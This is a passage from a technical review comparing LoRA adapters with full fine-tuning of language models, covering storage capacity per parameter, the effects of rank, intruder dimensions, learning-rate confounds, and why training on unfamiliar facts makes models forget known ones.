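| 64 | 100% | 59.3% | 100% |

The two models' scores are not directly comparable because Llama had more entries to learn. Xu and colleagues set the size of each directory in tokens. Llama uses fewer tokens per phone number, so its largest directory had about 8,000 entries, while Qwen's had about 3,200.

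The rank-64 adapter on Llama recalled every number when trained with MemFT, so it had enough capacity to hold them all. With standard training, it recalled only 59.3%, even though Xu and colleagues report that the loss had levelled off. These failures must therefore have come from the training method.

The poor results at rank 1 don't necessarily contradict those of Pletenev and colleagues, because adapters of the same rank can differ greatly in size. Xu and colleagues adapted the MLP block in only one layer for this test, while Pletenev and colleagues adapted all 32 layers.

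### Why the studies disagree about rank

Tan and colleagues found that storage per parameter rose from rank 1 to rank 16, whereas Back and colleagues found that efficiency peaked around rank 4. Part of the disagreement comes from the limited size of the PhoneBook and CounterFact datasets. A rank-1024 adapter has 256 times as many parameters as a rank-4 adapter, but the largest dataset is only 20 times the size of the smallest. Even if the rank-4 adapter learned only 1,000 tokens and the rank-1024 adapter learned all 20,000, the larger adapter's efficiency would be less than a twelfth of the smaller one's. The larger adapter might have learned far more, but there was no more data to test it on.

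The scoring also differs. Tan and colleagues gave each adapter more data than it could hold and counted the stored bits, including those from sequences it had only partly learned. Back and colleagues counted a dataset only if the adapter's score on it stayed above the threshold. An adapter that learned nine digits of every phone number would store most of the information but score zero on PhoneBook.

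Training time probably contributed too, but it is not the whole explanation. The rank-16 adapter that Tan and colleagues trained was already ahead after 16,000 steps, so moderately short training does not reverse the order. Back and colleagues, however, trained for less than a tenth as many steps, with far fewer examples per step.

Another possibility is that large adapters leave some of their rank unused. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, measured this using effective rank. The singular values of an adapter's update to a matrix, σ₁ to σᵣ, give the strength of each of its directions. If pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values, then

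effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2, but if one has 90% of the total strength and the other 10%, the effective rank is about 1.4. Sawada and Goyal found that effective rank grew more slowly than the rank they set, reaching only 361 at rank 896 on Qwen2.5-0.5B. When they added a term to the training objective that rewarded spreading strength more evenly across directions, the model also fitted its training data slightly better.

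This could help explain diminishing returns at high ranks, which Tan and colleagues did not test. But effective rank doesn't measure how many facts an adapter stores, since even one direction can in principle separate thousands of subjects. Tan and colleagues' results are better evidence about capacity at ranks up to 16, while Back and colleagues' results are more useful for predicting what an adapter will learn in a short training run.

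### Room for 3,000 facts at rank 1

These estimates make it possible to check whether the adapter that Pletenev and colleagues trained on 3,000 facts was anywhere near full. Each MLP matrix in Llama-3.1-8B connects a vector of 4,096 numbers with one of 14,336, so a rank-1 adapter needs 4,096 + 14,336 = 18,432 parameters per matrix. With three matrices in each of 32 layers, the total is

18,432 × 3 × 32 = 1,769,472 parameters

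At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter could hold about 3.5 million bits. If each answer takes 20 bits, enough to pick one option from about a million, 3,000 facts take 60,000 bits, or 1.7% of the adapter's estimated capacity.

The figure of 2 bits per parameter is the least certain part of this calculation, because it comes from much smaller models and much longer training. The table shows how the result changes with less favourable figures. The last row uses another experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which seven-eighths of the training tokens were "junk" that was not worth learning. The junk cut the storage of useful facts by a factor of 20 when each fact appeared 100 times.

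| Source of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Capacity in bits | Share taken up by 3,000 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 | 2 | 3,538,944 | 1.7% |
| Whole models, 100 repetitions per fact | 1 | 1,769,472 | 3.4% |
| Rank-1 adapter on the smallest Pythia model | 0.73 | 1,291,715 | 4.6% |
| Whole models, 100 repetitions per fact, mostly junk data | 0.05 | 88,474 | 68% |

The facts fit in every case, but barely in the last. These estimates all come from training longer than ten passes, but ten were enough here, since recall was 0.98.

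The figure of 20 bits per fact is also an assumption. A long or unusual name could take more, but even at 100 bits each, the facts would need only 8.5% of the 3.5 million bits. The calculation counts only the answers, but the adapter also has to distinguish the 3,000 subjects and may need some capacity to avoid changing the model's other answers. Pletenev and colleagues' adapter did change many of those other answers, even though by this estimate the facts needed little of its capacity.

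## What low rank costs compared with full fine-tuning

Even an adapter with ample capacity for its training data may learn less than full fine-tuning would, or learn more slowly. It may also damage the model's other abilities, either less or more than full fine-tuning does. The best-known answer is the title of Biderman and colleagues' paper, "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less". Later experiments suggest that both findings depend on the amount of data, the layers the adapter covers and the learning rate.

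### Code and mathematics at three ranks

Biderman and colleagues compared full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B with adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on all the attention and MLP matrices. They ran this comparison on code and on mathematics, with two kinds of training for each. Continued pre-training used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. Instruction fine-tuning used 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, or 103 million tokens of mathematics problems with worked solutions.

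HumanEval tests coding ability with 164 programming tasks, and a program counts as correct only if it passes every test supplied with its task. GSM8K tests mathematical ability. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after 20 billion tokens of continued pre-training, or after four passes over the instruction data.

| Training | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
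| Code, continued pre-training | 16.2% | 19.6% | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Mathematics, continued pre-training | 15.8% | 16.3% | 20.2% | 29.3% |
| Code, instruction fine-tuning | 35.8% | 41.7% | 49.8% | 47.0% |
| Mathematics, instruction fine-tuning | 58.0% | 62.4% | 62.5% | 64.2% |

In continued pre-training, no adapter kept up with full fine-tuning, and the gap grew with the amount of data. On code, the rank-256 adapter needed 20 billion tokens to do about as well as full fine-tuning did with 4 billion. On mathematics, the rank-16 adapter's final score was barely above the base model's 14.5%.

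High rank closed most of the gap in instruction fine-tuning. On code, full fine-tuning peaked at 49.7% after eight passes, about the same as the 49.8% that the rank-256 adapter reached after four. Full fine-tuning did better, though, when the researchers sampled programs with more randomness. Rank 16, a much more common choice, was well behind. In mathematics, rank 64 nearly matched full fine-tuning, perhaps because word problems in English are closer to Llama's pre-training data than code is.

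None of these benchmarks tests recall of particular facts from the training data. Twenty billion tokens of Python contain many facts, such as which arguments a library function takes, but HumanEval only tests whether a program works. An adapter could score badly because it lacked the capacity to store such details or because it learned general programming patterns less well, and the scores don't show which.

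### The rank of a full fine-tuning update

To investigate the gap, Biderman and colleagues subtracted the original weights from the fully fine-tuned ones. They measured the rank of each difference matrix by counting how many of its strongest singular directions were needed to account for 90% of the variance (the sum of the squared singular values). For one 4096 × 4096 query matrix, the count was more than 1,500. Even at the earliest checkpoint, after 0.25 billion tokens of code, the difference matrices had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. The rank rose with further training and was higher in MLP layers than in attention layers.

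The rank of a full fine-tuning update doesn't show what rank an adapter needs to do the same job, and Biderman and colleagues don't claim that it does. Nothing in full fine-tuning favours low-rank updates, so training could miss a good one. Much of the update may also be irrelevant to the task. Suppose full fine-tuning adds one useful direction of strength 10 to a 4096 × 4096 matrix, along with random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every weight. The strongest noise direction has a strength of only about 1.3, but there are so many noise directions that the useful one accounts for about 6% of the variance, and reaching 90% takes roughly 2,000 directions. A rank-1 adapter could still reproduce all of the useful part.

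Real updates may be partly like this, since Biderman and colleagues found that adding weak random noise to a matrix produced a similar pattern of singular values. They also ran the analysis only on continued pre-training for code, where the gap between the methods was large, so updates from instruction fine-tuning might have a lower rank.

### What each method forgets

The measure of forgetting is the average score on three multiple-choice benchmarks, where a higher score means less forgetting. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation, and in WinoGrande it picks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. Random guessing would average about 33%. The table covers the same training runs as before.

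| Training | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pre-training | 63.5% | 62.6% | 61.7% | 54.5% |
| Mathematics, continued pre-training | 63.7% | 62.7% | 61.6% | 61.8% |
| Code, instruction fine-tuning | 65.2% | 63.2% | 63.1% | 51.2% |
| Mathematics, instruction fine-tuning | 61.6% | 60.8% | 59.9% | 59.0% |

The adapters have a clear advantage on code. After 16 passes over the programming questions, the fully fine-tuned model had dropped to 41.4%, not far above guessing, while the model with the rank-256 adapter was at 51.7%. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways of restraining training, did not protect the model nearly as well.

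On mathematics, the rank-256 adapter forgot almost as much as full fine-tuning. In continued pre-training it forgot just as much and scored nine points lower on GSM8K, so full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off between learning and forgetting there. These benchmarks also provide little evidence about particular facts, because they do not track questions that the model could answer before training.

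Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, argue that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning largely because of how researchers choose the learning rate. Biderman and colleagues gave each method the rate at which it learned best. Liu and colleagues reproduced Biderman's result this way, but also tried lower rates, at which full fine-tuning learns a little less and forgets much less. On GPT-2, for every LoRA checkpoint they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. They found the same on Llama-2-7B trained on mathematics problems. These results required full fine-tuning to use the same optimiser as pre-training, and higher-rank adapters generally came closer to full fine-tuning.

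*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, presented at ICLR 2026, supports part of this argument. A smaller learning rate preserved much more of the models' general ability with similar results on the target task, though neither this nor LoRA removed the trade-off completely. The Llama experiment by Liu and colleagues covered only mathematics, where full fine-tuning already looked good. The strongest case for LoRA at that scale is in code, which they tested only on the much smaller GPT-2.

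### Intruder dimensions

LoRA also changes weights differently from full fine-tuning. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training, partly on checkpoints that Biderman and colleagues had released. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the existing vectors with large singular values, while LoRA often added new ones, which the paper calls intruder dimensions. These are singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix whose cosine similarity to every singular vector of the original is below a chosen threshold.

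A direction can be unlike all the original ones even though together they span the whole space. With 4,096 of them, a direction that combines them all equally has a cosine similarity of only 1/64, or about 0.016, to each.

Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruder dimensions in Llama-2-7B adapters up to rank 256, but not in one of rank 2048. To test whether they cause forgetting, the researchers changed the strength of the top intruder in each matrix after training:

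W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Here W₀ is the original matrix, ΔW is the trained update, σ is the intruder's strength, and u and v are the intruder's output and input directions. Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. With λ at 0.3, a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics lost 0.1% in test accuracy, while the damage to the model's predictions of ordinary pre-training text fell by a third. Weakening an original direction of similar strength increased the damage. This is good evidence that the intruders cause some of the forgetting, and that the model can do the task without them at full strength.

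LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning in most of the single-task experiments, even when both reached the same accuracy. But at high learning rates, adapters on RoBERTa, a small language model, developed more intruders and forgot more than full fine-tuning did. When the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next, intruders accumulated and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks. A developer who merges a new adapter into a model every month could have the same problem.

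Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, explain why full fine-tuning avoids intruders. A new direction appears among a matrix's top singular directions only if the update's strength along it exceeds a threshold set by the original matrix's singular values. Suppose the threshold is 2. An update concentrated in one direction might have a singular value of 10 and create an intruder. An equally large update spread evenly over 1,600 directions would have a singular value of 0.25 in each and create none.

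The tests covered 18 adapters for seven models. The calculated threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one in 82% of layers, but using each adapter's median threshold for all its layers does about as well. The theory is more useful for identifying which layers contain intruders and limiting the update in those layers. A rule based on the thresholds reduced forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model without reducing task performance. Low rank can produce intruders but does not always do so. Among the rank-256 adapters, the share of layers with intruders ranged from none in OLMo-2 to 91% in Mistral.

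### When adapters match full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines Lab looked for the conditions under which LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instruction-following and reasoning data, with ranks from 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate for each setup. It compared the models' loss, which varies less than benchmark scores do.

High-rank adapters learned at almost the same pace as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then slowed, and those with lower ranks slowed sooner. Limited capacity would explain this pattern, but so might other effects of rank that show up only in longer training.

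The choice of layers mattered even with small datasets. An attention-only adapter of rank 256 did worse than an MLP-only adapter of rank 128, although both had about 0.25 billion parameters. Adding attention layers to an MLP adapter did not improve results further. Biderman and colleagues had also found that most of the gains on code came from the MLP layers. Studies that adapt only attention, as the original LoRA experiments did, can therefore overstate how far low rank falls short of full fine-tuning.

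The learning rate is easy to get wrong. Across 14 models, Thinking Machines Lab estimated that the best rate for LoRA was 9.8 times that for full fine-tuning. The ratio may be closer to 15 for very short runs, because LoRA's matrix B starts at zero and changes to matrix A have almost no effect until B has grown.

In the main comparison in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), full fine-tuning came out ahead of LoRA over 15 training runs per method on a model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. But the preset learning rates turned out to be four times too high for both methods, which lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 percentage points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. Poorly chosen learning rates also affect comparisons between versions of LoRA. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports that supposedly improved variants peaked at about the same level as the original once each had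 a well-tuned rate.

LoRA also compares less well with full fine-tuning when batches, the sets of examples a model processes before each weight update, are large. On 10,000 reasoning examples, the gap widened as batches grew, and raising the rank did not help. Thinking Machines Lab suspects that the product BA is harder to train than a whole matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so a developer can often avoid this problem.

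In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning, which is expected if each reward supplies at most about one bit of information. Hugging Face repeated this part of the Thinking Machines Lab work with a three-billion-parameter model. Over 500 steps, the average reward followed the same curve with a rank-1 adapter as with full fine-tuning. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* reports that LoRA also matched full fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B with small datasets, in both supervised and reinforcement learning, and that LoRA's best learning rate was again about ten times higher.

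Baseten (2025), which sells computing services for AI models, extended the comparison to larger supervised datasets by training adapters to write clinical notes. Ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above kept up. Each example had about 1,000 tokens of output, making about 30 million in total. If each token carries one bit of information and each adapter parameter stores two, an eight-billion-parameter model would need an adapter of about rank 6 to hold them. It is encouraging that this estimate falls between the ranks that fell behind and those that kept up, but so rough a calculation could easily have been off by a factor of several.

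LoRA also needs less arithmetic. For an N × N matrix, full fine-tuning takes about 3N² multiplications per token: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the error back to earlier layers and N² to work out how to change the weights. LoRA replaces the last part with operations on A and B, for a total of 2N² + 6Nr. When N is 4,096, this is 67% of the multiplications in full fine-tuning at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256. Even so, Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA tended to run more slowly than full fine-tuning with standard software and a fixed batch size.

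### Rank and knowledge benchmarks

Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025) address knowledge more directly in *How Much is Too Much?* by comparing what they call recall tasks with reasoning tasks. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on MMLU, on GSM8K and on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, and tested each model on separate questions from the same benchmark. The adapters had ranks 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 and covered only the attention layers.

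| Model and benchmark | Before training | LoRA, lowest to highest score across ranks | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMLU | 37.0% | 57.2–57.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama, MedMCQA | 45.5% | 50.8–51.9% | 49.6% |
| Llama, GSM8K | 81.7% | 65.4–71.1% | 56.3% |
| Qwen, MMLU | 31.2% | 65.5–66.2% | 60.9% |
| Qwen, MedMCQA | 11.3% | 21.2–32.1% | 27.7% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 58.3% | 66.9–75.0% | 71.3% |

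Rank barely affected MMLU scores but had a larger effect on GSM8K scores. Rathore and colleagues conclude that rank has little effect on recall, and suggest that LoRA beat full fine-tuning on MMLU because it disturbed the model's existing knowledge less.

Much of this improvement is better explained by a change in answer format than by new knowledge. An answer counted only if it matched the reference string exactly, and the scores before training are suspiciously low. This Llama model usually scores in the high sixties on MMLU, so the rise from 37% to 57% can hardly be new knowledge. Qwen's 11.3% on MedMCQA is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that many of its answers were in the wrong format.

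Training on one subject also improved scores on others. After training on medical questions, Llama's score on legal questions rose from 34% to 58%. Practice at answering multiple-choice questions carries over easily between subjects, even though medical facts don't help with legal questions. The medical training also raised Qwen's GSM8K score to 77.5%, higher than the score of any Qwen model trained on GSM8K itself.

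The comparison with full fine-tuning is also doubtful. Rathore and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, using 5 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. If the best rates for the two methods differ by a factor of about ten, a shared rate must be far from the best for at least one of them. Llama's GSM8K score fell from 81.7% to 56.3%, apparently because the rate was too high for full fine-tuning, though training on the dataset's short solutions may have contributed. The results are therefore good evidence that rank 8 is enough to learn how to answer a multiple-choice test, but weak evidence about the rank needed to learn new facts.

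### Comparing the studies on equal terms

Biderman and colleagues and Thinking Machines Lab seem to disagree mainly because they studied different amounts of data. An adapter on all the attention and MLP matrices of Llama-2-7B has about 2.5 million parameters per unit of rank. At two bits per parameter, its capacity is 80 million bits at rank 16, 320 million at rank 64 and 1.28 billion at rank 256. The table shows the size of each dataset, at one bit per token, divided by these capacities. A figure above 1 means the data would exceed the adapter's capacity.

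| Training data | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, instruction fine-tuning (73 million tokens) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Mathematics, instruction fine-tuning (103 million) | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| Mathematics, continued pre-training (14.7 billion distinct tokens) | 184 | 46 | 11 |
| Code, continued pre-training (20 billion) | 250 | 63 | 16 |

Limited adapter capacity accounts for the largest gaps. In continued pre-training, even the rank-256 adapter had room for less than a tenth of the information in the data, and Thinking Machines Lab agrees that LoRA does worse when the data exceed the adapter's capacity. The mathematics instruction results also fit this explanation, because the data exceed the capacity of a rank-16 adapter but not a rank-64 one, and LoRA nearly caught up at rank 64.

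Training settings may explain some of the remaining gap. In continued pre-training on code, Biderman and colleagues used the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning, which could have held LoRA back. On mathematics, they used a rate four times higher for LoRA and it still fell far behind, so the learning rate is unlikely to be the main cause. Their large batches may also have hurt LoRA, but the largest, with 768 examples, were in instruction fine-tuning on mathematics, where the gap was small.

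The programming questions are harder to reconcile. A rank-64 adapter should have had four times the capacity they required, yet it solved 41.7% of HumanEval problems after four passes, compared with 49.8% at rank 256. Both adapters covered every layer, so differences in layers cannot explain the gap. Batch size is unlikely to explain it either, since its effect did not depend on rank in Thinking Machines Lab's experiments. Four passes may be too few for an adapter to use all its capacity, so that a larger one learns more in the same time. HumanEval may also reveal differences that an average loss would hide, because one wrong token can stop a program from working.

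A few thousand short facts make a far smaller dataset than any in the table. If capacity explains the difference between the methods, a low-rank adapter should do as well or nearly as well as full fine-tuning at adding that many facts, as long as it covers the MLP layers and has a suitable learning rate. The programming results give some reason for caution, because a higher rank helped there even when a lower one had spare capacity.

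## Why training on unfamiliar facts makes a model forget known ones

Teaching a model new facts can make it worse at questions it could already answer. The rank-1 adapters that Pletenev and colleagues trained learned thousands of facts but also changed many answers that had been right. Researchers often call these errors hallucinations, which here means wrong answers to questions the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Most of the evidence on their cause comes from full fine-tuning, but a few experiments test whether low rank reduces the damage.

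### Slow learning, then damage

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on sets of 6,142 short factual questions, such as where a place is or whom someone married. They varied only the share of Unknown facts between sets. None of the subjects or answers in the test questions appeared in training, so the model had to rely on what it already knew. A drop in test accuracy therefore meant that it had become worse at using that knowledge.

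The model learned known facts much faster than new ones. Its accuracy on validation questions peaked after five to ten passes over the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. Continuing to 50 passes taught it the rest but lowered its test accuracy, from 43.0% to 38.8% when half the examples were Unknown.

A training set with more Unknown facts also has fewer known ones, which could itself lower accuracy. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues removed the Unknown examples from each set and trained on the rest. Removing them made almost no difference to accuracy when training stopped at the best point. After 50 passes over the data, the models trained without Unknown facts did clearly better, and the gap grew with the share of examples removed. Unknown examples were therefore harmful, but mainly once the model had learned them. Stopping early avoids most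 of the harm but leaves most of the new facts unlearned, so it only helps developers who don't want the model to learn those facts.

A simple linear formula describes the results well:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned / all examples)

If half the examples are Unknown, learning all the Unknown ones lowers accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points, which matches the drop from 43.0% to 38.8%. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy across training sets and stages of training. For seven kinds of question absent from training, the coefficients were smaller, at +3.2 and −3.0. So learning the locations of unfamiliar places made the model slightly worse at answering questions such as who founded a company.

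These averages understate the damage to well-known facts, because a third of the test questions were Unknown and the model got nearly all of them wrong anyway. When Gekhman and colleagues trained only on Unknown facts, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. When they trained only on HighlyKnown facts, accuracy on those questions ended at 98.4%.

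All of this comes from full fine-tuning of one model, so it is not direct evidence about adapters. The paper's appendix confirms this setup and leaves LoRA to future research.

In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with a rank-64 adapter. They trained Qwen2-7B only on MaybeKnown questions, all of which the model had answered correctly at least once. Afterwards, 3,192 of 34,426 HighlyKnown questions (9%) had dropped below MaybeKnown, meaning the model no longer gave the right greedy answer with any prompt. No question dropped that far when they tested the original model twice, so chance does not explain the losses. With Llama 3 8B, only 1% of HighlyKnown questions dropped that far. Training an adapter can evidently make a model forget known facts even when the data contains no unfamiliar ones, but how much it forgets depends on the model.

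### Three explanations

One possible explanation is that the model learns a habit of guessing. Ordinary fine-tuning data gives an answer to every question, including questions the model cannot answer from memory. These examples may teach the model to produce something plausible whether or not it knows the answer, and it may then guess even when it does know. John Schulman described this possibility in a 2023 talk, and it should apply to unfamiliar facts of any kind.

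Another possibility is that the model runs out of storage. If pre-training has nearly filled its weights, new facts can be stored only by displacing old ones. Forgetting should then increase with the number of new facts and affect old facts of every kind.

The third explanation is interference. As the two-dimensional example of ROME illustrated, changing what the model stores under one key can also change what it retrieves for overlapping keys. If this is right, the model should forget more about an old subject when its internal representation is more similar to that of a new one.

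One experiment by Gekhman and colleagues seems to favour the behavioural explanation. They replaced the answers to the Unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then declined to answer many test questions, but its accuracy on the rest was 61.8% both at the best stopping point and after 50 passes. However, this change removed both the new facts and the encouragement to guess from the training data, so interference would also explain why the damage disappeared.

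### Invented places and random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish between the three explanations. They first reproduced the basic effect by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 new facts. In the first one or two passes, the model learned the answer format, and its accuracy on held-out known facts rose to 93%. As the model learned the new facts, this accuracy fell to 78%, then levelled off once the model had learned nearly all of them. When the model was trained only on known facts, its accuracy ended at 95.8%.

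Two larger models, with seven and eight billion parameters, ended at about 85–86% accuracy, compared with 95–97% when trained without new facts. Their accuracy fell further on MaybeKnown facts, which they knew less securely, dropping by 18 to 19 percentage points. Training only on well-known facts also reduced the smallest model's accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts, from about 16% to 5%.

For the main test, Kaplan and colleagues invented facts about which country a place is in. Some of the place names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions were worded the same way for both kinds of name, and the answers were always real countries. The model was trained on between 1,000 and a million of these facts, and it learned all of them in every case.

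With a million name-like places, accuracy on held-out known facts fell 39 percentage points from its peak, but with random identifiers it never fell by more than four points, whatever the number of facts. Replacing the real countries used as answers with invented names or random labels made little difference, with losses of 38 to 41 points for name-like places and about four for random identifiers.

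A shortage of storage cannot explain this result, because the two sets contained the same number of facts. The new facts would also have needed little space. Specifying one of about 200 countries takes 7.6 bits, so a million such facts take 7.6 million bits. At two bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can hold about three billion bits. Even if pre-training had filled it completely, adding the new answers should have displaced only about 0.25% of what it had stored.

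The result is also evidence against the model having learned a general habit of guessing, since both sets trained it to answer questions whose answers it could not have known. It is harder to rule out a narrower habit, in which the model guesses when a question contains something that looks like a place name but treats random identifiers as a special case.

Kaplan and colleagues then varied the similarity in smaller steps by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with random ones. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's hidden states for these names and for real cities, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind.

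| Invented name | Similarity to real cities before training | Drop in accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Forgetting increased with similarity at every step. Interference would produce this pattern, but so could a habit of guessing that extends to similar names.

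The hidden states provide better evidence. In all conditions, the hidden states for known places shifted by about 5% (measured as one minus the cosine similarity) during the first pass, while the model was learning the format. The shift then stayed at about 5% when the new places had random identifiers, but grew to about 11% when they had name-like labels such as Bergadena. Learning about the name-like places had therefore changed how the model represented real ones, which a habit of guessing does not obviously explain.

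### How overlap leads to forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model in which a single matrix W stores all the facts. Each subject x has a key kₓ, the vector that represents it, and each possible answer y has an output vector u_y. If f(x) is the stored answer for subject x, then

W = Σ u_f(x) kₓᵀ

where the sum runs over all stored subjects. To answer a question about x, the model gives each answer a score and chooses the highest:

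score of y = u_yᵀWkₓ

Suppose the model now trains on a new fact with key k_new and answer vector u_new. One step of training changes the matrix by

ΔW = η(u_new − ū)k_newᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, and ū is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current probability for each answer. As the model learns the fact, ū approaches u_new and the update shrinks. Like ROME's correction, this update has rank one, but it has no counterpart to the matrix C⁻¹, which helps ROME avoid frequently used directions.

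For an old subject with key k_old, the update changes the score of answer y by

η × u_yᵀ(u_new − ū) × k_newᵀk_old

The middle factor is how much the update favours answer y, and it is large when y is the new answer. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. If this overlap is zero, the old subject's scores do not change.

Suppose the keys for Bergadena and Milan both have length 1, and learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Bergadena by 5. If the keys have an overlap of 0.6, the score of "Greece" for Milan rises too, by 3. If "Italy" was ahead by only 2 for Milan and its score does not change, the model now answers that Milan is in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, the score of "Greece" for Milan would rise by only 0.5, and the model would still answer correctly.

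When a model learns many facts, their effects on an old subject push towards different answers and partly cancel out, like random noise. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the probability of forgetting an old fact as

P(forget) ≈ g( m / (η√(S/d)) )

The terms are:

- m is the margin, or how far the right answer's score was ahead of the next best before fine-tuning.
- S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old key and all the new ones, which equals the number of new facts times their mean squared overlap.
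- d is the number of dimensions in a key.
- g is a decreasing function, so a larger margin means less forgetting.

The typical size of the noise is η√(S/d), so doubling every overlap has the same effect as learning four times as many facts. The formula may also explain why MaybeKnown facts are forgotten more than HighlyKnown ones, since MaybeKnown facts presumably have smaller margins.

The derivation makes several simplifying assumptions, including that keys stay fixed during training and that every new fact has a different answer. However, keys shifted in the experiments, and the invented places share a limited number of countries. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much forgetting occurs.

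Even some of those predictions fail if the measured cosine similarities are used as the overlaps. A million random identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 would make S at least 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places could make it at most 10,000. The formula would then predict more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused a loss of about four points and the name-like places a loss of ten. One possible reason is that all hidden states share a common component, which raises every cosine similarity without causing much interference. Similarity seems to indicate which known facts are at risk, but we cannot yet use it to predict how many a model will lose.

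### Whether low rank protects known facts

Kaplan and colleagues also trained adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices, using the same 8,000 known and 8,000 new facts. They compared LoRA with other ways of limiting changes to the weights. The best of the other methods was elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that seem important for known facts. In every case, accuracy on held-out known facts started from a peak of about 0.93.

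| Method | New facts learned | Final accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.946 | 0.780 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | About 0.95 | 0.814 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.948 | 0.826 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.948 | 0.834 |
| Self-distillation | 0.934 | 0.908 |

Low-rank adapters protected known facts only slightly better than full fine-tuning did. Full fine-tuning lost 15 percentage points from the peak, compared with about 12 at rank 16 and 10 at rank 64. The adapters learned more slowly but followed the same pattern, and most of the loss had occurred by the time they had learned the new facts.

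The simplified model suggests that this is because limiting the rank, or the size of the weight changes, does not specifically protect old facts whose keys overlap with new ones. A very low rank might even make interference worse. At rank 1, an adapter reduces every subject to a single number at each matrix, so it can hardly respond to new subjects without also responding to known ones. This could explain why rank 64 protected more facts than rank 16, the reverse of what Biderman and colleagues found with their more general tests of forgetting. But the difference is only two points, from one model and two ranks, so it may not mean much.

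The adapters may also cause more forgetting in normal use than Kaplan and colleagues measured. They used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for every method, although LoRA's best rate is usually about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Their formula predicts more forgetting at higher rates.

### Self-distillation

Self-distillation was much more effective because it limits changes to the model's predictions instead of its weights. It works as follows:

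1. The model trains on known facts for one pass, which teaches it the answer format.
2. The researchers save a frozen copy of the model at this point, called the teacher.
3. The model continues training on both known and new facts, with a penalty for making predictions that differ from the teacher's.

The training objective in the last step is to minimise

L = L_task + λL_distill

L_task is the ordinary training loss. L_distill is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's next-token probabilities and the model's, averaged over the positions in the training text. λ, which Kaplan and colleagues set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty. With a higher λ, the model kept more known facts but learned new ones more slowly.

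The two terms conflict on new facts because the teacher cannot give the correct answers. The model still learned 93.4% of the new facts and lost only two percentage points on held-out known facts. A frozen copy taken before any fine-tuning hindered the model's learning because it had not yet learned the format, while later copies had already begun to forget.

In another experiment, Kaplan and colleagues trained on 10,000 name-like places and applied the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary of about 150,000. The model lost about three points, compared with ten in ordinary training. Applying the penalty to 76 random tokens did not help. The benefit therefore seems to come from preserving the relative probabilities of plausible answers, such as how much more likely Italy is than Greece.

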